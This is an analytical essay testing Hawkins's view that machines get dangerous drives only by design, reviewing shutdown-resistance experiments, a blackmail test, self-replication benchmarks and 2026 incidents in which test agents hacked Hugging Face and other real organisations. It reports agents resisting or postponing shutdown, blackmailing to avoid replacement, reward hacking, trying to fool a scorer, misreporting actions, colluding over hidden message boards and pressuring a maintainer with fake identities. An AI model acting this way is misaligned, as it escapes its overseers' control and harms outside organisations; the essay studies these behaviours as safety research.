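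*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had objected that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* treats this as a less serious problem.

Thornley proposes giving a machine no preference between shorter and longer operation, while it still prefers to do good work for as long as it runs. This differs from using exact compensation to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will choose either one if it comes with an extra penny. But someone who cannot say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a musician will probably still be unable to say if the lawyer's salary rises by a penny. If a machine lacks a preference about how long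 it runs in this second way, a small change in what it expects to achieve will not make it prefer to stay on, and designers do not have to calculate the exact compensation.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. It requires, among other things, that a machine's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about its work not depend on each other. Russell's coffee robot violates this requirement, since it cares about its switch only because it cares about coffee.

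### When a drive must be put in and when it must be kept out

Hawkins claims that a machine will not have a drive to survive unless its designers put one in. This holds for systems that only predict. It also holds for a machine with a goal if the machine looks only one step ahead, has no choices left to make, or would lose more by resisting shutdown than it could gain.

Hawkins's claim fails for a machine that judges plans by their distant results, expects to make useful choices later and can prevent its shutdown without giving up much. Many ordinary goals give such a machine a reason to stay on, even if nobody builds one in. Its designers have to keep it from acting on that reason by making it value shutdown correctly, keeping it suitably unsure what people want, or giving it preferences that do not favour a longer life. They also need a way to train or build these properties into a real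 machine, which a proof about ideal agents does not provide.

The designers of Hawkins's Mars robots could leave out fear, ambition and every other human emotion, but they would still have to design the robots to stop when told to.

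## Experiments that test AI systems for self-preservation and replication

Nobody has built robots like the ones Hawkins would send to Mars, but developers now sell agents that carry out long computing jobs on their own. Researchers can order such an agent to stop halfway through a job and record what it does. Developers don't try to give these agents a desire to keep running. If the agents resist shutdown anyway, that counts against Hawkins's claim that a machine will have dangerous drives only if its designers put them in. How strongly it counts against the claim depends on why they resist.

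### Orders to stop in the middle of a job

In the newest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at ten random points, added an order to stop, and had a language model respond as the agent. The recordings covered 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks, and 50 sessions in which real developers had worked with a coding agent. The order came in six versions, including a plain request to stop, an emergency elsewhere in the company, and a notice that the team had cancelled the job. Testing seven models on every combination made 63,000 trials.

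An agent may have a good reason to ignore an order to stop, because outsiders can hide false orders in the files it reads. The researchers therefore let the models check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from their operator. With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of trials on the software repairs, 3.6 percent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions.

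The researchers had also run the first two sets of tasks without the signature check. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often each model stopped in response to a false order planted in a file or database result.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false order (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
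| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for a real order, but it also stopped for most of the false ones. Qwen ignored almost half the real orders and all the false ones. Fable 5's failures disappeared once it could check who gave the order. For most models, then, much of the apparent resistance in the third column probably comes from uncertainty about who gave the order.

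Some models confirmed the signature and still did not stop, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not submitted it.

Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to sort the reasons the tested models gave. In the developers' sessions, the tested models put the task first in 26 percent of the failures, called the order suspicious in 21 percent, and said the work was nearly finished in 8 percent. In another 19 percent, they agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. The researchers had told the models that they could stop, postpone or refuse, so a model might reasonably have thought all three were acceptable.

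The notice that the team had cancelled the job produced the fewest failures in all three settings. One would expect this of an agent that keeps going for the sake of its task, because cancelling the task removes its reason to continue. In the runs without a signature check, however, an order from a human overseer produced the fewest failures.

The test measures only what a model does after it receives the order, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to give the order would get a perfect score.

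### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known earlier experiment came from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2025. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

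The researchers had not told the models in those runs to allow the shutdown. When they did, the resistance rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

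*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in the whole study, and resistance rates of up to 97 percent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. That is higher than any rate above, presumably because the instruction was worded or placed differently.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these results give little reason to expect a catastrophe. The models did no significant harm, the study used a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

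The later results partly support him. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that had most often failed to stop, almost always stopped in the 2026 test when it could check the signature. But Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5 each failed to stop in more than a fifth of the command-line trials without the check, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models.

### Ambiguous instructions

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models in Palisade's experiment were confused about what people wanted. Palisade had told them to finish the maths and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which mattered more.

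They built a similar experiment and ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When told in advance that it must allow a shutdown, the model complied at once in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. The researchers then added that this instruction took precedence over everything else and spelled out how to comply. With those changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time.

The researchers also ran two conditions to test whether the models wanted to survive. In one, they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and a newer model would replace them. In the other, they returned to the less clear instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had finished the maths. All three models complied every time in both conditions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original experiment is poor evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.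 They also noticed that Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be a trick, so it may not have taken the threat seriously.

Palisade's researchers answered that they had never claimed to have found that the models wanted to survive. They also thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task. But they disagreed that clearer wording solves the problem, because some models in their tests still resisted shutdown after being told that it took priority.

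Others rejected the word "ambiguity" and argued that a model that avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its work is behaving as Omohundro predicted. If an explicit instruction stops it, the model may still have identified an advantage in staying on but given the instruction more weight. On this view, developers would have to anticipate and forbid every harmful shortcut.

Nanda thought it mattered a great deal whether a goal comes from the current instructions or persists from one job to the next. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can tell it in ordinary language that stopping comes first. That would be easier than what the designers of the coffee robot had to do, which was to calculate a high enough value for obeying a new order. It works only if the model keeps treating the instruction as more important than the task, and if someone remembers to include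 it.

### When breaking a rule is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether agents break rules because doing so helps them. The researchers gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to finish some analyses before the computer it was using went out of service. It could ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown. The researchers varied the conditions one or two at a time, with 210 runs per condition.

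| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, and the prompt uses existential language | 1.4% |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure can't finish the job | 17.6% |

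The agents took the shortcut most often when they could not finish without it, and hardly ever when it was useless. Dramatic language made no noticeable difference. A review of the transcripts suggested that in 83 of the 86 cases overall, the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the approved procedure first.

These rates are low for a test designed to tempt the agents. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against the people the agents worked for, but some agents misreported what they had done, for example by describing an unapproved transfer of funds as approved.

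### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic published the most widely discussed experiment, "Agentic Misalignment", in June 2025. It tested sixteen models from several developers. A model working for a fictional company read emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, at a rate of up to 96 percent according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

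Anthropic also varied the scenario to find the cause. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no other conflict with the company's goals. This result is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task than anything in Palisade's experiment, and it is the best evidence in these studies for something like a wish to survive. Warnings in the instructions did not eliminate the harmful behaviour.

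This is still not strong evidence of self-preservation. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates self-preservation in current systems as only "weakly plausible". It notes that the models sometimes justified their actions by their value to the company, and that the blackmail scenario left harmful action as the only way to preserve their goal. A model good at solving problems might have treated blackmail as the intended solution. The review adds that neither of the two studies it considered looked for subtler self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources over a long period.

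According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma was enough to reduce the blackmail rate to zero. These conversations were quite different from the test, because the model did not use tools or face any threat to itself. That makes it less likely that the training improved behaviour only in this test.

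A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes other harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a change to computer code. Fixing the blackmail did not make agents trustworthy in general, though neither of these behaviours is obviously an attempt to keep running.

### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several research groups believed they had succeeded. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They fear that researchers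 who worry about AI may similarly find what they expect.

Critics object that many studies of "scheming" AI rely on striking anecdotes and lack proper control conditions. A model that receives two contradictory instructions has to disobey one of them. If it is told both to keep solving problems and to shut down, and it keeps solving problems, a researcher can report that it tried to avoid shutdown. The critics suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better, to see whether it wavers in the same way when nobody would consider the behavior dangerous.

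They make a similar criticism of the blackmail experiment. The researchers had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has a settled character. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

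The dessert comparison is a good way to test what causes a model to waver about stopping, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the wavering is. A model that wavers about dessert does little harm, whereas an agent that wavers about stopping may do damage before anyone can intervene. The comparison to an actor has the same limit, because a program that plays a blackmailer while it controls a real email account sends real threats.

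Later experiments have answered some of the other complaints. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared matched conditions and counted actions without relying on the models' stated reasoning, and Biyani and colleagues interrupted recordings of real work. Palisade's study has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The rates in the newer studies are mostly far below those that made headlines, which suggests that the critics were right about how much the older scenarios contributed to the results. Summerfield and colleagues did not rule out scheming, and they give reasons why it might arise.

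### Two ways resistance could arise without a designer

One way is through the text that a language model learns to predict. People who fear death wrote nearly all of it, and it includes stories about machines that fight to stay alive. When a prompt describes an AI system learning that it will be replaced, the model may predict that the system will plead, threaten or resist, because characters in that position usually do.

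Hawkins could again reply that a machine can predict resentment without feeling any. But a language model's predictions are also its output, so if someone connects that output to an email account and the model predicts that the character sends a threat, the program sends one. The effect on the person who receives it is the same whether or not the program feels anything.

The other way is through reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent earns one point for each job it finishes and nothing otherwise, and during training it runs into error messages, time limits and missing permissions. If it finishes 60 percent of such jobs when it looks for a way past the obstacle and none when it gives up, training strengthens the habit of getting past obstacles. The agent may later treat an order to stop as another obstacle, even if nobody ever tried to stop it during training. Developers who anticipate this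 can prevent it by including orders to stop in the training and rewarding the agent for obeying them.

Neither explanation requires a machine to have an old brain, to reproduce or to have a designer who wants it to survive.

### Which experiments tell them apart

If resistance to shutdown comes from the task, it should disappear when the task is finished or staying on no longer helps. If it comes from stories about survival, it should depend more on how threatening the situation sounds and on what text the model was trained on.

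Most of the evidence from agents at work suggests that their behaviour comes from the task. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, the models accepted shutdown once they had finished the maths, and the threat of being wiped made no difference when the instructions were clear. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, usefulness affected the results more than existential language, which had no effect. The blackmail by models that faced only replacement is more consistent with the influence of stories.

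In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and measured their behaviour. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The study measured misalignment in general, not self-preservation specifically.

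*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on single replies arguing that its continued operation mattered because a shutdown would lose accumulated knowledge and unfinished work. In longer conversations about shutdown or replacement, the model then argued for keeping itself on. In one example, it played a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts and made its own case clearly, but it did not refuse or deceive anyone. The researchers chose this training deliberately, so the study shows that text can produce such behaviour but does not show that ordinary text does so.

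In a statement quoted in Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic said it believed the original cause of the blackmail was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The results of Tice and colleagues make this plausible, but the statement is not experimental evidence, and a developer has some interest in blaming something other than its own training methods.

There is less direct evidence that reinforcement learning is responsible. The experiments show that trained agents resist shutdown in order to complete their tasks, but an agent could also have learned such persistence from text about determined people. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of reward for completed tasks. The closest study is by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023), which *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown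 Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises. Models with more training from human feedback, a form of reinforcement learning, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But the study measured answers to questionnaires, and human feedback rewards replies that people like rather than completed tasks.

### Being able to replicate and trying to

The self-replication that Hawkins fears requires a system that can copy itself and also does so without permission. Researchers have tested the two separately.

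The UK AI Security Institute measures AI systems' ability to replicate with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining a model's files and computing power, running a copy on another computer and keeping that copy going. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 percent of attempts on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60 percent.

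The average combines stronger results at getting money and computing power with weaker ones at running a copy and keeping it going. To replicate, a system has to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The tests were simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its figures cover only models released by October 2025, so they may understate what newer ones can do.

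The institute reported no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have looked for spontaneous replication by giving agents tasks in which copying themselves might help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent manages a computing service under heavy load or with limited resources, without being told to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports a similar evaluation of more than 20 agents and finds the risk of self-replication widespread under such pressure. It also finds that an agent's success rate at replicating is a poor guide to how risky it is, which is a good reason to distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to do so.

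These findings conflict less than they seem to. Engineers routinely start extra copies of a program when too many people are using it, so an agent that does the same may be doing its job. The risk is that an agent makes more copies than the job needs or than anyone has allowed. Such copying is closer to Omohundro's argument about copies than to the reproduction of bacteria.

### Whether language models count against Hawkins

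Hawkins does not regard language models as intelligent, so he could say that none of these experiments concerns the machines he has in mind. This is a good defence of his claim that a system can be intelligent and have no drives of its own, because a language model's resistance to shutdown is not evidence about whether an artificial neocortex would resist it.

It is a weaker defence of his claim about designers. Hawkins has supported that claim with examples of machines he does not consider intelligent, such as cars and ordinary computers, which he says will not develop purposes by themselves. By the same standard, a language model that resists an order nobody designed it to resist can be evidence against the claim, even if he does not consider the model intelligent.

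Hawkins could reply that the developers designed the agents to finish their tasks, and that the agents are sometimes too stubborn in doing so. That describes most of the results well. Resistance that disappears when the task ends, or when someone gives a clear instruction, is not much like hunger, and the experiments have found no settled wish to survive. But if everything training produces counts as something the designers "put in", his claim is true by definition and no longer reassuring. He meant that a dangerous machine would require a deliberate decision, and nobody decided that Kimi K3 should postpone a confirmed shutdown to submit its work.

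Hawkins could also say that an artificial neocortex would learn mainly from its own senses and would not absorb people's fear of death from their writing. That would remove one source of resistance to being stopped, but only while the machine did not read, and Hawkins accepts that people learn from books and presumably wants his machines to do so too. The other source, rewards for finishing tasks, would remain. The Thousand Brains Project plans to use reinforcement learning in later versions of Monty, and if those versions are rewarded for finishing tasks, their designers will have to check whether they still stop when told to.

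## What AI systems in use have done

Hawkins asks why anybody would build a machine that refuses to stop. Nobody sets out to build one, but companies now have an ordinary reason to build machines that keep working when they run into problems. An agent left to repair software overnight is of little use to a customer if it quits at the first error message. Country News notes that AI companies market agents as the future of business. OpenAI, in its August 2026 technical report on an attack by its own agents, calls the ability to work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks.

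Hawkins expected few designers to bother giving machines emotions, but developers do add persistence on purpose, because it is part of what customers pay for. This fits his claim that a machine will have dangerous drives only if its designers put them in. The claim is reassuring only if developers can add persistence without also getting behaviour they did not choose.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents relevant to Hawkins's argument, in which AI agents attacked real organisations. All the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave.

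### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a secret string of text as proof. This was impossible for some of the programs, though the test's makers had not intended that. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

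Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that an agent with an impossible task had started leaving messages for other agents in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

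Within hours the agents worked out how the test generated its secret text, which was enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to try to learn more about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

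Hawkins fears self-replication because it lets the harm from one failure spread. In this case the harm spread without self-replication, because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents, and by the afternoon hundreds of them were using what one had discovered that morning.

### Task, survival or neither

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

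| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the listed conduct served to raise the agents' scores on their tasks, and none of it was aimed at survival. Omohundro's argument about resources predicts the agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials. Nobody had asked them to collect passwords, but passwords were useful for almost anything they might try next.

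Agents volunteered for several of the group's experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their tasks. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided that the information would be worth more to the others.

A machine with a constant drive to survive would be unlikely to volunteer for this. But the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the secret text too early. Volunteering also ended only one run of a model, and the model itself remained.

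Still, the volunteers often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", although the test did not ask them to help anyone, so they were not simply pursuing their own scores. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. Helping served neither the assigned task nor self-preservation, and no designer had decided that agents should risk their own work for strangers.

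Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### What the training had rewarded

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters off.

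When OpenAI reviewed the prototype's training, it found that the model had earned rewards for breaking rules. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which strengthened the behavior. OpenAI also found that in one of the training runs that produced the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

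This is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than the laboratory shutdown tests provided. Stories about rebellious machines may have influenced the model at the start, but they can't easily explain why the behaviour became more common during later training. However, the model was also becoming more capable, and OpenAI did not report a matching run without the faulty rewards.

Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to think were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI concludes that "persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment."

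In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1 percent of its former level when they ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. This supports the view that developers can control much of this behaviour by plainly telling agents to stay within bounds. But OpenAI had also told the ExploitGym agents to use only the intended weakness, and they went to great lengths to get round that rule.

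This seriously weakens Hawkins's claim about design. OpenAI chose persistence and cooperation, which a sensible customer might want, but not the cheating, the tampering with records or the raid on another company.

### Whether people could stop it

The attack ended partly by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and two wrote that they would wait.

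When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the break-in and began shutting down the tests. They stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July.

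Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the missed warnings as the main news in the technical report. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the damage, replaced the store with an empty one and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

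Hawkins considers a disaster improbable partly because a machine would have to control enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. The incident supports him on this point, because these agents had nowhere near enough resources to do that, and people ended it within days of understanding what was happening.

But an agent doesn't need to overcome human efforts to stop it if nobody is trying to. For more than a week after the first break-in, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to. Stopping one group of agents also did not solve the whole problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator powers over OpenAI's software store. Hawkins's condition concerns how much a machine controls, but in this case how long people took to notice mattered more.

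The incident provides less evidence about his other condition, that a machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore later ones. The agents broke a rule in their first instruction, and Wijk and colleagues do not report that any agent refused an order to stop.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

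The conduct served the task in all three cases. In one incident, Mythos 5 decided to publish a piece of harmful software on a public registry. This required an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number. None worked, and it found a free email provider instead. Nobody had designed the model to seek money, and it had no use for money except to pay for the number.

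The software ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security removed it after about an hour. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing it would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

The other two models responded differently to the same kind of evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic thinks newer models may be behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

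Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the runs in which Claude had good reason to believe what it had been told, but it fits the four runs of Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it first found signs of trouble, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

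### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

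*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a case in which agents tried to add malicious code to a software project open to volunteer contributors. They also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Hawkins wrote in 2004 that intelligent machines would have no special ability to manipulate people. These agents at least tried to manipulate the maintainer, though the institute reports in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm.

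Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents were trying to complete their assigned challenge, so this conduct also served a task. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not explicitly told them what they must not do on the internet. According to Cyber Daily, the institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and ended the tests. People who were watching for trouble could stop the agents quickly, but by then the activity had gone on for three days.

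### How far to trust the incident reports

Agents misbehaved in about 8 percent of the institute's runs and in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. These rates are not directly comparable, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. None of the three organisations ran the same test with similar agents that it had not trained to persist, so nobody can say how much persistence contributed to the behaviour.

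The companies also decide what outsiders see. OpenAI asked for a review only of the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues give the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. They took no payment and stand by their findings, but they admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

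The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. At present, a company that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes what it finds may appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. A July article in Fortune (2026) says they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's technical report also says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They were misaligned with the purpose of the test, but not with the score. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the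 incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were.

The evidence for the agents' motives has a further weakness. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers in the table of reasons come from this kind of analysis, and the researchers had no time to check them closely.

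### How much AI research AI systems do

Hawkins also claims that machine intelligence will not multiply itself quickly, because learning takes time. The Hugging Face agents' research into cheating is a small test of this claim. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When the agent that started the board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent then directed the work of hundreds of others. It did not have to repeat the research or be trained again.

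Another of the agents' projects supports Hawkins. Their computers sometimes reset themselves, and the agents investigated why, because a reset might let them replace an impossible task with an easier one. They first blamed a shortage of memory, then predicted from a handful of cases that resets would come in regular waves, and were wrong both times. However fast they could think, they had to wait for more resets. The project also didn't make the underlying model more capable, since the agents were learning about their surroundings and not designing a successor.

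The investigation itself shows how much research AI systems can do and how slow it can be to check their work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to have agents analyse some 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not have done it in that time without the agents. But one agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, another invented differences between two sets of records, and the investigators did not notice some of the errors for some time.

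In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both findings are Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 percent figure.

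The two findings fit together. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over at least half the work. The calculation is rough, because leading a piece of work is not the same as doing all of it, and cheap agents may also do research that nobody would otherwise have attempted. It also describes a moving target. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months.

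A faster pace of research leads to runaway improvement only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next one. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If every doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much research, the second takes 1.33 years and the third 1.78, so progress slows down. If research becomes twice as fast and the next doubling requires only 1.5 times as much, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years.

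Hawkins's argument about training time predicts something like the first case. Anthropic's figures fit either case, because they measure how much of the work Claude leads and how fast the company is moving, but not how much harder each improvement is than the last.
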